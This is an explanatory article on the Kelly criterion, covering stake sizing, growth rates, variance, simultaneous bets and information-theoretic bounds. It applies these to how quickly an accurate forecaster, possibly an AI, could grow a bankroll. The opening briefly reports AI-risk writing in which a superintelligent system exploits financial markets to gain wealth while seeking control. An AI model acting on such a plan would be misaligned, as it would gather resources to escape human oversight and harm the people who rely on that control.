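# Kelly betting and how fast a forecasting edge can compound into a fortune

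## Repeated bets, edges and compounding

Kelly betting is a rule for deciding how much to stake on each of a long run of favourable bets. John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. The mathematics behind it also bears on how fast a forecaster more accurate than the market can get rich.

Gamblers and fund managers have long wanted to know how fast a forecasting edge can compound into a fortune. More recently the question has come up in the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence, where some people expect a superhuman predictor to fund itself by trading. AISafety.info's introductory article *AI can win a conflict against us* lists exploiting financial markets among the ways a superintelligent system might build wealth while trying to take control. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, attributes a similar picture to the philosopher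 Nick Bostrom. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a team of ten professionals ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

Getting rich from good forecasts also depends on how much you bet. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who first put Kelly's rule to practical use in blackjack, writes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (1997) that a gambler must find bets with a positive expected profit and know how much to put on them.

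### Prices, odds and edges

A market price implies a forecast. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys it for 50 cents breaks even on average if the candidate has a 50% chance of winning, so the price implies a probability of 50%, just as a price of 20 cents would imply 20%.

The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little theory supported treating the implied probability as what traders believe. Wolfers and Zitzewitz responded in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) with a broad class of models in which the price is usually close to the traders' average belief. The dispute matters less to a bettor, because the implied probability is the break-even point whatever anyone believes. Buying makes money on average if the event is more likely than that.

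Betting odds give the same information in another form. At odds of 4 to 1, a winning $1 stake earns $4 of profit, so the bettor breaks even if the event happens one time in five, and the implied probability is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Bookmakers offer shorter odds than they think are fair in order to make a profit. *Against the Odds*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of gambling, gives the example of a bookmaker who thinks the true chance is one in five and offers something like 3.5 to 1, which implies about 22%. A customer who agrees with the bookmaker about the chance and bets anyway loses 10 cents on the dollar on average. If plenty of customers still want the bet, the bookmaker infers that the chance must be higher than one in five and shortens the odds to 3 to 1. A forecaster therefore has to be more accurate than the bookmaker by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin, and its own betting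 tends to move the odds against it.

The edge is the expected profit per unit staked. If a contract costs q and pays 1 when an event with true probability p happens, the edge is p/q − 1. For example, if a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 60% chance of happening, one dollar buys two contracts worth $1.20 on average, so the edge is 20%. If the true probability is only 50%, a bettor who feels sure it is 60% has no edge at that price.

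A steady supply of 60% coins at a market price of 50% is a fairly modest advantage by the standard of Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), which makes a rough guess at what the best possible AI forecaster could do. When the market is at 50% and the event happens, such a forecaster would on average have said between 54% and 62%. The 60% coin can't be compared directly with that range, because the range is an average over only the events that happen. A forecaster who correctly gives a 60% chance on half of these questions and 40% on the other half would average 52% on the events that happen, since some of the 40% events happen too. Alexander's figures are anchored on analogies, including one to chess handicaps, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

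### Putting the winnings back in

The standard example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Bets on heads pay even money, so a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it. The edge is again 20%.

Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* starts with a cautious player who has $100 and bets $1 on each of 300 tosses. The player can expect to make $60. Because every bet is $1, the last toss adds no more to the expected profit than the first.

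When a player stakes a share of current wealth, each win enlarges the next stake. Reinvestment makes gains multiply rather than add, so two 20% gains in a row make 44%. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) listed reinvestment among the essential requirements of his theory, along with the freedom to vary the size of the bet. His counterexample was a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That man should put the dollar on whatever has the highest expected profit.

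Staking everything on every toss gives the highest expected wealth of any way of betting on this coin. A player with $100 has a 60% chance of holding $200 after the first toss and a 40% chance of holding nothing, which averages to $120. Expected wealth rises by the same 20% on each later toss and reaches $3,834 after twenty tosses.

But the player survives only if all twenty tosses come up heads. The chance of that is 0.6 to the twentieth power, or about 0.004%. If about 27,000 people each played this way with $100, roughly one would end up with $105 million and the rest would have nothing. The average of $3,834 is that one person's fortune divided by the number of players.

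| Stake on each toss, starting with $100 | Average wealth after 20 tosses | Median wealth after 20 tosses | Chance of having nothing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $104 | $104 | 0 |
| 20% of current wealth | $219 | $150 | 0 |
| Everything | $3,834 | $0 | 99.996% |

Better odds hardly help a player who stakes everything on each bet. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, Ferguson considers a gamble that wins two times in three. Staking everything each day for twenty days multiplies expected wealth by 315 but bankrupts the player with probability 99.97%.

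People do make this mistake with real money. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave $25 each to 61 people, most of them students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms, and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin that had a 60% chance of landing heads. The instructions stated the 60% in bold type. The players could keep what they made up to $250, a limit they learned of only when they came near it. Eighteen of them bet their entire balance on a single flip at some point. A third of the group finished with less than they started with, including the 28% who went bust. Only 21% reached the limit, whereas simulated players who staked any constant share between 10% and 20% of their balance reached it about 95% of the time. The real players' average stake was within that range, at 15%, but they did badly because they bet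 far too little on some flips and far too much on others, and because two thirds of them bet on tails at least once.

### Logarithms, growth rate and doubling time

The strategy that maximizes expected wealth ruins nearly everyone who follows it, so long runs of bets require a different measure of success, usually the logarithm of wealth. The natural logarithm (ln) of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A long chain of percentage gains and losses, which is awkward to average directly, therefore becomes a sum of small positive and negative numbers.

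Consider a player who stakes 20% of current wealth on every toss, which happens to be the share at which this coin makes wealth grow fastest. Heads multiplies wealth by 1.2 and adds 0.182 to its logarithm. Tails multiplies wealth by 0.8 and takes away 0.223. The loss counts for more than the gain, and rightly so, because one of each leaves the player with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original sum. Since heads comes up 60% of the time, the average change per toss is

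g = 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201.

This is the growth rate, the long-run average increase per toss in the natural logarithm of wealth. Over many tosses, by the law of large numbers, the share of heads settles near 60%, so the player's actual average gain in log wealth per toss settles near g. Kelly chose the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets" and the law of large numbers applies to it. He said explicitly that he had no theory about how much people enjoy money.

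The all-in player's growth rate is minus infinity, even though the edge is still 20%. The logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity, so even a small chance of total loss outweighs any number of wins.

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. Wealth doubles when its logarithm rises by ln 2, or about 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate g. That is about 34 tosses for the coin, and about seven years for an investor with a growth rate of 0.10 a year.

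In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events. If the account is right, the money doubled nearly sixteen times, or about once every 13 days. At the same pace, another seven months would have produced more than $100 billion. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because the AI had already made the easiest profits on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. The rapid doubling came from a small account trading in a market with a limited number of mispriced contracts.

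### Average wealth and typical wealth

The growth rate describes how a typical player's wealth grows. The average wealth across all players can be far higher, and the gap widens with every bet.

Haghani and Dewey calculated what their game would have cost them without the $250 limit. Half an hour leaves time for about 300 flips. A player who starts with $25 and stakes 20% each time gains 4% per flip on average, so the average final sum after 300 flips is $3,220,637. The median player flips 180 heads and 120 tails and finishes with $10,504, which is 420 times the starting sum but about a three-hundredth of the average.

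The difference comes from a few very lucky runs. A player who flipped 210 heads would end up with about $2 billion, and cases like that, though extremely rare, raise the average. Only about 4% of players would reach that average.

Average wealth doubles every 18 flips and median wealth every 34. Anyone who estimates how long a forecaster needs to become rich by compounding the expected profit per bet is using the average, and will get an answer that holds only for a lucky few. The median is the better figure for a single forecaster with a single bankroll. After n bets, median wealth is the starting sum multiplied by e (about 2.718) to the power g × n, where g is the growth rate.

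### Return for risk

How fast wealth can grow depends on risk as well as edge, and two bets with the same edge can differ greatly in risk. In Lynn's second example, a bettor can get odds of 5 to 1 on rolling a six with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time. The expected profit is 20 cents per dollar, the same as with the coin, but the bettor loses four times out of five on average and makes up for it with an occasional large win.

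The standard deviation measures this risk by how far results typically fall from their average. It is about $0.98 for a $1 bet on the coin and $2.40 for a $1 bet on the die. Dividing the expected profit by the standard deviation gives about 0.20 for the coin and 0.08 for the die, so the coin offers well over twice as much expected profit per unit of risk.

Investors make the same comparison with the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* defines it as a portfolio's expected return minus the risk-free return, divided by the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns. Subtracting the risk-free return leaves only the return for bearing risk. By convention, the returns and standard deviation are yearly. Haghani and Dewey put the American stock market's real return over the previous fifty years at a little over 5% and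 its standard deviation at about 15%, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.33 without subtracting a risk-free rate. They noted that many observers expected a future ratio nearer the coin's 0.2.

The ratio measures the quality of the bet and doesn't depend on the size of the stake. Someone who stakes everything on each toss of the coin has five times the expected return per toss of someone who stakes 20%, and five times the standard deviation. Both have a ratio of 0.2, but the one who stakes everything will almost certainly go broke.

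Comparing two such ratios also requires knowing how often each bet can be made. The coin offers a ratio of 0.2 per toss, and a player can toss it 300 times in half an hour, enough to multiply typical wealth by 420. An investor who could make the same bet only once a year would need 34 years to double their wealth.

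## The stake that maximises growth

The 20% stake on the 60% coin comes from a short calculation, which works for any bet with two outcomes. Suppose a bet earns b dollars of profit per dollar staked with probability p and forfeits the stake otherwise. A bookmaker would call these odds of b to 1. If the bettor stakes a share f of current wealth, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The growth rate is the average change in the logarithm:

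g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

At the stake that makes g as large as possible, the derivative with respect to f is zero:

pb/(1 + bf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

The first term is what a slightly larger stake adds to log wealth through wins, and the second is what it takes away through losses. As the stake rises, the first term shrinks, because each extra dollar won is a smaller proportion of a larger sum. The second term grows, because each extra dollar lost comes out of a smaller remainder. The two are therefore equal at only one stake, and g peaks there. Multiplying out gives pb(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + bf), and solving for f gives

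f* = (bp − (1 − p))/b.

This is the Kelly fraction. The numerator is the edge and the denominator is the odds, so Lynn sums up the rule in *The Kelly Criterion* as edge over odds. If the edge is zero or negative, the bettor stakes nothing.

For the coin, b is 1 and p is 0.6, so f* is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. Lynn's loaded die has the same 20% edge but pays 5 to 1, so the Kelly fraction is 0.2/5, or 4%. At that stake, the bankroll's growth rate is 0.0038 per roll, and it doubles in about 182 rolls, compared with 34 tosses for the coin.

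The formula also works when the bets differ. If they are independent and come one after another, log wealth is a sum with one term per bet, so the bettor maximizes the total by maximizing each term with that bet's own p and b. On a prediction market, where a contract costs q and pays 1, the formula simplifies to (p − q)/(1 − q).

### Too little and too much

| Stake on the 60% coin | Average gain per toss | Growth rate g | Typical wealth | Median after 300 tosses, starting with $100 |
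|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.0150 | doubles in 46 tosses | $9,100 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.0201 | doubles in 34 tosses | $42,000 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.0147 | doubles in 47 tosses | $8,300 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.0024 | halves in 283 tosses | $48 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.0340 | halves in 20 tosses | less than 1 cent |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, while the growth rate peaks at 20% and then falls. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so staking 15% or 25% still gives about 94% of the maximum growth rate. Staking half the Kelly fraction gives about 75%. Even so, a modestly lower growth rate leaves the bettor with much less money after 300 tosses, as the last column shows.

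Growth reaches zero at a stake of about 38.9%, just under twice the Kelly fraction. Thorp gives the example of a weaker coin that lands heads 53% of the time. Its Kelly fraction is 6%, which doubles typical wealth in about 385 tosses, and growth reaches zero at a stake of 11.97%. Wealth eventually passes any level if the stake is below this critical value. If the stake is above it, wealth tends to zero, even though every bet has a positive expected profit. At exactly the critical stake, wealth keeps swinging between arbitrarily high levels and levels arbitrarily close to zero.

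Overbetting by a given amount therefore slows growth at least as much as underbetting by the same amount, and it exposes the bettor to larger losses along the way. A bettor who stakes twice the Kelly fraction ends up with about the same typical wealth as one who doesn't bet, despite taking much more risk.

### Edge and variance

For small stakes there is a simpler formula that also covers bets with many possible outcomes. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. If a dollar staked has a mean profit of m and a variance of s² (the square of the standard deviation), and m is small, the growth rate is approximately

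g(f) ≈ mf − s²f²/2.

The first term is the expected profit. The second is the volatility drag, which grows with the square of the stake. The curve is a parabola that peaks at f* = m/s², the mean divided by the variance, where the drag is half the expected profit. Doubling that stake doubles the expected profit but quadruples the drag, so the two become equal and growth falls to zero.

The approximation is good for the coin, where it gives 20.8% and the exact stake is 20%. It is less accurate for the die, where it gives 3.5% and the exact stake is 4%. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) gives the exact Kelly fraction for a two-outcome bet as m/(m + s²/(1 + m)), which approaches m/s² as the edge shrinks.

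Two prediction-market contracts show how much the variance matters. A forecaster correctly gives a 92% chance to an event priced at 90 cents, and a 12% chance to another priced at 10 cents. Both estimates are two percentage points above the market's. The edge on the first contract is only 2.2%, but the bet is so safe that the Kelly fraction is 20%. The second contract has an edge of 20% but a Kelly fraction of only 2.2%. The growth rates are close, at 0.0024 and 0.0021 per bet. Ranking the contracts by edge alone would put the second far ahead, even though the first makes money grow slightly faster.

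With investments the stake can exceed total wealth, because investors can borrow. The mean used in the formula is then the average return minus the interest rate. Thorp made rough estimates for the S&P 500 index of American shares from historical data: a yearly return of 11%, a standard deviation of 15% and an interest rate of 6%. The formula gives 0.05/0.0225, or 222% of wealth, so the investor would borrow $1.22 for each dollar of their own. At an interest rate of 8%, the stake falls to 133% of wealth. The two-point rise in the interest rate cuts the position by 40%, and a two-point error in the estimated return would change it by the same amount.

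### Several bets at once

A forecaster on a prediction market usually holds many contracts at once, and the single-bet formula can't size them one by one. For ten 60% coins tossed together, the formula would give ten stakes of 20%, twice the money the bettor has. The right stakes maximise the expected logarithm of wealth over every combination of wins and losses.

Thorp solved the problem exactly for two coins tossed at the same time. If each independently lands heads 60% of the time, the bettor should stake 19.2% of wealth on each, slightly less than the 20% for a coin tossed alone. With ten such coins, the best stake is about 9.99% on each, which leaves about 0.1% of wealth in cash. The growth rate for the ten together is 0.143, compared with 0.201 for ten tosses in a row. Growth is lower because the bettor has to commit all the stakes before seeing any of the results.

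When the edges are small, the adjustment is tiny. Long (2026) proved in *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* that, for a fixed set of independent bets, the joint stakes differ from the single-bet stakes only by amounts on the order of the edge cubed. With two coins that each have a 2% edge, the stake on each drops from 2% to 1.9992%. But the reductions add up across bets, so a bettor with hundreds of positions can't ignore them.

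The loss disappears if the bettor can buy parlays, which are tickets that pay only if several bets all win, with their odds multiplied together. Long shows that the bettor can then solve each event separately and multiply the answers. For the two 60% coins, that means staking 16% of wealth on each coin singly and 4% on a parlay on both landing heads, and keeping 64% in cash. If both coins win, the bettor has 1.44 times the original wealth, the same as after two successive wins with 20% staked each time. The other outcomes also match those of successive bets.

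Correlation between the bets changes the stakes far more. If two 60% coins always land the same way, they act as a single bet, and the bettor should put 10% of wealth on each. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate Thorp cites for blackjack hands at the same table, the stake on each coin would be about 13%. If the coins never both lose, the bettor should stake half of wealth on each, since the worst result is to break even. Thorp warns that correlations alone don't determine the exact stakes, which depend on the probability of every joint outcome.

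That is why the computation gets hard. Each extra two-outcome bet doubles the number of combinations, and Tepelyan and Lam, of Bloomberg, put the limit of direct calculation at about 24 bets, or 17 million combinations. For independent bets, they avoid this limit by rewriting the logarithm as an integral of exponential functions. The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent bets the average of a product is the product of the averages. Each bet then contributes one factor, so the work grows in proportion to the number of bets. On test problems with ten bets, the method matched the growth rate from direct calculation to within four parts in ten million, and they then used it on simulated markets with up to 200 bets. In these large problems the best portfolio usually has nearly all the money at stake, as with the ten coins.

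Choosing which bets to make is easier than sizing them. In a companion paper, *Utility-Invariant Support Selection and Eventwise Decoupling for Simultaneous Independent Multi-Outcome Bets* (2026), Long proved that a bettor can decide which outcomes to back by looking at each event alone, provided the events are independent and the best portfolio keeps some cash. Bettors with very different attitudes to risk would back the same outcomes and differ only in how much they stake. The proof fails when events depend on one another, and Tepelyan and Lam likewise leave correlated bets to future work. The recent advances therefore apply much better to a portfolio of unrelated questions than to, say, fifty contracts on the same election.

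### From Bernoulli to Thorp

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli applied the logarithm to gambling in 1738, more than two centuries before Kelly. He wrote about a game in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that the value of money to its owner rises with the logarithm of the amount, which makes the game worth the same as a certain $4 to a player with no other wealth. Thorp points out that this doesn't fully remove the paradox, because a game whose prizes grow fast enough has infinite value even in logarithms.

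Kelly arrived at the same quantity by a different route, and Lynn thinks he had probably not read Bernoulli. Bernoulli was valuing single gambles and had to make an assumption about how much people value money. Kelly studied a long series of bets by a gambler who received tips over an unreliable communication line. This setup let Kelly connect the growth rate to the information in the tips. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed Kelly's paper to Thorp at MIT in 1960. Thorp had just worked out how to count the cards dealt in blackjack to tell when the remaining ones favour the player, and he needed a rule for how much to bet then.

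Blackjack doesn't fit the simple formula exactly, since a card counter often has to keep making small bets while the odds are unfavourable. Thorp gives a simplified case in which half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and the other half 49%. A player who could sit out the bad hands would stake 2% of their bankroll on the good ones. If the player has to bet a third as much on bad hands as on good ones, the best stake on good hands falls to 1.2%.

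In 1994 Thorp tested a sports betting system that a young computer scientist had developed. He put up $50,000 and sized the bets by Kelly's rule. Over 101 days of betting they staked about $2 million in total, with a typical edge of about 6%, and made $123,000. The model had predicted about $89,000. Thorp attributes part of the difference to luck and part to cautious estimates of the edge, which he preferred because overbetting costs more than underbetting. They stopped because the system needed someone in Nevada to carry large amounts of cash between casinos, and it earned too little to compete with Thorp's other business.

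That business was the securities markets, where by his own count he placed $80 billion of bets over thirty years. In one trade in 1983, his partnership bought $330 million of shares in the telephone company AT&T, which was about to break up, and sold short $332.5 million of shares in the companies that would replace it. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) Whatever happened to the telephone business, the two positions would be worth nearly the same, so the risks almost cancelled and a very large stake made sense.

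### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with rivals who stake a fixed share each time. He left open whether someone who varied the stakes, for example by betting more after a loss, could do better. The mathematician Leo Breiman settled most of this question in 1961, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*.

Breiman assumed that the bettor plays the same game repeatedly, in independent rounds, and that each round has a finite number of possible outcomes with known probabilities and fixed payoffs. He also assumed that money is infinitely divisible. A rival bettor may use any rule to choose each stake based on past results.

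His first result on wealth is that the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges, with probability one, to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. The second applies to any rival who never risks total ruin. In each round, the rival gives up some expected log growth compared with the Kelly bettor. If these shortfalls add up to infinity over time, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. If they add up to a finite sum, the rival falls behind by only a finite factor. On the 60% coin, the shortfalls add up to infinity for someone who stakes 19% forever, but to a finite sum for someone who stakes 10% for the first hundred tosses and 20% from then on.

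*Optimal strategies for repeated games* (Finkelstein and Whitley, 1981) extended the theory beyond finite lists of outcomes and showed that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1 after any number of rounds. For example, a rival who stakes everything on the first toss then has 2/1.2 times the Kelly bettor's wealth with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, which averages to exactly 1. The bound implies that no rival has more than a 10% chance of ever being ten times as rich as the Kelly bettor.

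The long-run advantage in these theorems can take a very large number of bets to appear. Thorp considers a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly fraction is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, a player who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% or 3% on the same tosses. It takes a million tosses to make the lead nearly certain.

Breiman's other main theorem is about the time needed to reach a distant goal, which bears more directly on how fast a forecaster can make a fortune. In a favourable game, Kelly's rule takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer on average than any other strategy, however large the goal is. As the goal grows without limit, the other strategy's expected time minus Kelly's approaches the other strategy's total shortfall in log growth divided by Kelly's growth rate. This is never negative, so no strategy is faster in the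 limit. The limit result requires that the possible changes in log wealth under Kelly's rule are not all whole multiples of one step.

The 60% coin shows why the theorem holds. No strategy can raise expected log wealth by more than 0.0201 per toss, and multiplying wealth by 1,000 raises its logarithm by 6.91, so every strategy needs at least 343 tosses on average. The Kelly bettor may overshoot the goal on the last toss, but by at most a factor of 1.2, which is equivalent to about nine tosses of growth. Kelly betting therefore takes between 343 and 352 tosses on average, and no other strategy can be faster by more than about nine tosses.

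Overshoot matters when the goal is near. Breiman guessed that the fastest strategy was to follow Kelly up to some threshold and then stake just enough to reach the goal with one win. Hayes (2011), in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, disproved this using the example of a coin that lands heads two times in three and pays 2 to 1. Kelly's rule says to stake half, so each toss either doubles or halves the player's wealth. This is the fastest strategy for a player who starts with a half, a quarter or an eighth of the goal. But from 7/18 of the goal, any strategy of Breiman's form takes 4⅔ tosses on average, while a player who first stakes about 36% of their wealth can average 4⅓.

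## The ceiling that information sets on growth

Kelly's problem came from communication theory. Shannon had defined the rate at which a channel carries information and shown that a sender who encodes messages suitably can transmit at that rate with almost no errors. Engineers also wanted to use the rate to judge systems that involve no coding, such as radar, but they had no good reason to think it meant much there. Kelly looked for a case in which the rate matters without coding, and he found one in a gambler who learns results over a private wire and can still bet at the old odds.

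Such gamblers existed. Tune (2013) says in the lecture notes *Gambling with Side Information* that AT&T's main customers were horse-racing rackets, mostly under mob control. The rackets sent results from the East Coast to the West Coast, where some bookmakers were still taking bets. Tune adds that the title of Kelly's paper was changed to remove "unsavoury" elements.

### The private wire

Kelly's first example is a noiseless wire that carries the results of baseball games between two equally matched teams. The gambler can bet on each game at even money and can't lose, so the best stake is everything, and wealth doubles with each game. At one game a week, $100 becomes $102,400 after ten weeks.

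The second wire is noisy and sometimes names the wrong team. If it is right with probability p, the gambler faces the same problem as someone betting on a biased coin, and the Kelly fraction is 2p − 1. A correct report then multiplies wealth by 2p and a false one multiplies it by 2(1 − p), so the growth rate is

g = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With base-2 logarithms, the same expression gives the number of doublings per game, which is also Shannon's rate for this wire in bits per game. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, so the gambler's money doubles every 34 games, as it does with the 60% coin. A wire that is right half the time carries no information. One that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the gambler can bet against it.

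### What the market's mistakes are worth

Most prices are not 50 cents. When a contract costs q and the event has probability p, the Kelly fraction is (p − q)/(1 − q). At that stake a win multiplies wealth by p/q, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, puts these into the growth formula and gets

D(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

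This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the true probabilities and the market's. It is zero if the price is right and positive otherwise. If the event is less likely than the price implies, the bettor buys the opposite contract and the formula stays the same.

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and the event has a 40% chance of happening. The bettor stakes 14.3% of wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1.333 and a loss by 0.857, so the growth rate per bet is 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.0226. Typical wealth doubles in about 31 such bets.

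No bet on this contract grows wealth faster than the Kelly bet. In a market without fees, a bettor who spreads money over all the outcomes in proportion to their prices gets it back whatever happens. Holding cash is therefore the same as holding such a spread, and any bet divides all of the bettor's wealth between the outcomes. If the bettor puts a share w on the event and the rest against it, the growth rate is D(p||q) − D(p||w). The second term is never negative and is zero only when w equals p, so the best division matches the true probabilities. For the 60% coin, that means $60 on heads and $40 on tails. The bettor ends up with $120 after heads and $80 after tails, the same as if they had staked $20 on heads and kept $80 in the bank.

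Kelly noted the odd consequence that the gambler "ignores the posted odds" when dividing the money, although the odds still determine how much the gambler makes. Stiffelman writes that a bettor has to disagree with the market and be closer to the truth.

Relative entropy also connects betting to the log score, the usual way of grading forecasts. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and the event happens, the forecaster's score is higher by ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 = 0.182, which is also how much a Kelly bet at that price adds to log wealth. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) states the general result that, for bets between two people, the growth rate is the difference between their log scores. Comparing a forecaster's log scores with those of market prices on the same questions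 therefore shows what Kelly betting would have earned, before fees, if the bets had come one after another. The identity holds even if the forecaster's probabilities are wrong, though the growth rate can then be negative.

A bettor can profit from D(p||q) using only public information. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyses 353 million trades on two prediction exchanges and finds that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50%. If contracts priced at 70 cents paid out 75% of the time, anyone who knew this could double their money in about 112 bets without knowing anything about the individual races.

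Tune gives a case in which the odds don't reflect information that everyone can see. A dealer turns over a shuffled deck of 26 red and 26 black cards, and a gambler can bet at even money on the colour of each card before it appears. The gambler divides all their wealth between red and black in proportion to the number of cards of each colour left. This gains nothing on the first card, when both colours are equally likely, but doubles the gambler's money on the last, when the colour is certain. Over the whole deck, wealth grows by a factor of 9.08 regardless of the order of the cards. Even-money odds would be fair if all 2⁵² colour sequences were equally likely, but only about one in nine of them has 26 cards of each colour. The logarithm of 9.08 is the relative entropy for the whole deck.

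### Small gaps, slow growth

When the gap d between the true probability and the price is small, relative entropy is close to

g ≈ d²/(2q(1 − q)).

The formula follows from the earlier mean-variance approximation, in which the growth rate at the best stake is the squared mean divided by twice the variance. Here the mean is the expected profit per dollar staked, d/q, and the variance is about (1 − q)/q.

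The growth rate depends on the square of the gap, so halving the gap quarters the growth rate. A bettor with half the gap earns half as much on each dollar staked and should also stake half as many dollars. At even odds the formula reduces to 2d². The table shows how quickly the doubling time lengthens as accuracy falls towards 50%.

| Chance of being right at even odds | Kelly fraction | Growth per bet, in bits | Bets to double typical wealth |
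|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | 3,470 |
| 52% | 4% | 0.0012 | 866 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster who improves from 51% to 52% accuracy cuts the doubling time by three quarters, a bigger percentage gain than moving from 80% to 90%. If the market improves by one point and lowers a forecaster's accuracy from 52% to 51%, their growth rate falls by three quarters.

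The same gap produces faster growth when the price is far from 50 cents, because the denominator is smaller. A gap of two percentage points gives a growth rate of 0.0008 per bet at a price of 50 cents and about 0.0022 at 10 or 90 cents. This is why the 92% and 12% contracts in the previous section grew at similar rates despite their very different edges. The approximation becomes inaccurate at extreme prices. For an event with a 4% chance and a price of 2 cents, it gives 0.0102, while the exact growth rate is 0.0079.

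### What a private signal adds

The gap between price and truth may differ from one question to the next, depending on what the forecaster learns. Mutual information measures how much a signal is worth on average. The definition uses entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the possible outcomes. Mutual information is the entropy before the signal arrives minus the average entropy afterwards:

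I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where X is the outcome and Y is the signal. For the baseball games, the uncertainty is 1 bit before the report. After a report that is right 60% of the time it is 0.971 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.029 bits, which matches the growth rate in doublings per game.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how fast a forecaster can get rich, because two signals with the same accuracy can carry very different amounts of information. Suppose one wire is right 55% of the time on every game. Another identifies the winner with certainty in one game out of ten and gives no information about the rest. A gambler who uses the second wire and guesses the other games will also be right 55% of the time. When betting, the second gambler stakes everything on the games the wire identifies and nothing on the others. The first wire carries 0.0072 bits per game and the second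 carries 0.1, so the first gambler's money doubles every 138 games and the second's every ten.

Kelly also covered markets whose prices are wrong to begin with. Without fees, the maximum growth rate is the mutual information plus the relative entropy between the probabilities without the signal and those implied by market prices. If prices already reflect everything the public knows, only the mutual information remains.

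In *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988), Barron and Cover extended this limit from bets to investments of any kind, including a stock market with any joint distribution of returns. They proved that each bit of information at most doubles an investor's wealth. Their proof compares two investors. One knows the true probabilities and the other believes false ones, and each holds the portfolio that would grow fastest if their beliefs were right. If the false beliefs were true, the second investor would be the Kelly bettor, and the expected ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's would be at most 1. Any growth-rate advantage the first investor has must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and it is at most their relative entropy. For signals, the false beliefs are the probabilities before the signal and the true ones are the probabilities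 after it. Averaging the bound over the possible signals gives the mutual information.

The investor reaches the bound in what information theorists call a horse race, a market in which exactly one outcome pays and the investor can bet on each. Prediction markets without fees are horse races in this sense. According to Stanford University's *portfolio theory* page, on the work of Thomas Cover and his colleagues, the bound is reached only in such markets.

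In other markets, a signal may add nothing to growth. Barron and Cover give the example of two stocks, one that always keeps its price and one that falls to either half or three quarters of its price with equal probability. A signal that reveals which fall is coming carries one bit of information, but it can't increase the growth rate of an investor who can only buy, because that investor should hold the first stock either way.

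Mutual information can also convert Alexander's range of 54% to 62% for the best possible AI forecaster into a growth rate. This assumes that half of the events priced at 50% happen and that the forecaster's probabilities are correct and always equally far from 50%. To give the actual outcome a probability of 54% on average, it would have to say 64% on half the questions and 36% on the other half, and its money would double in about 17 bets. To average 62%, it would have to say about 74% and 26%, and its money would double in five or six. If it instead reached the same averages by being certain about a few events and saying 50% on the rest, its money would double in about twelve bets and four, respectively. These figures are as rough as the range, and they ignore fees and assume that the forecaster's bets don't move the price.

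### The perfect predictor

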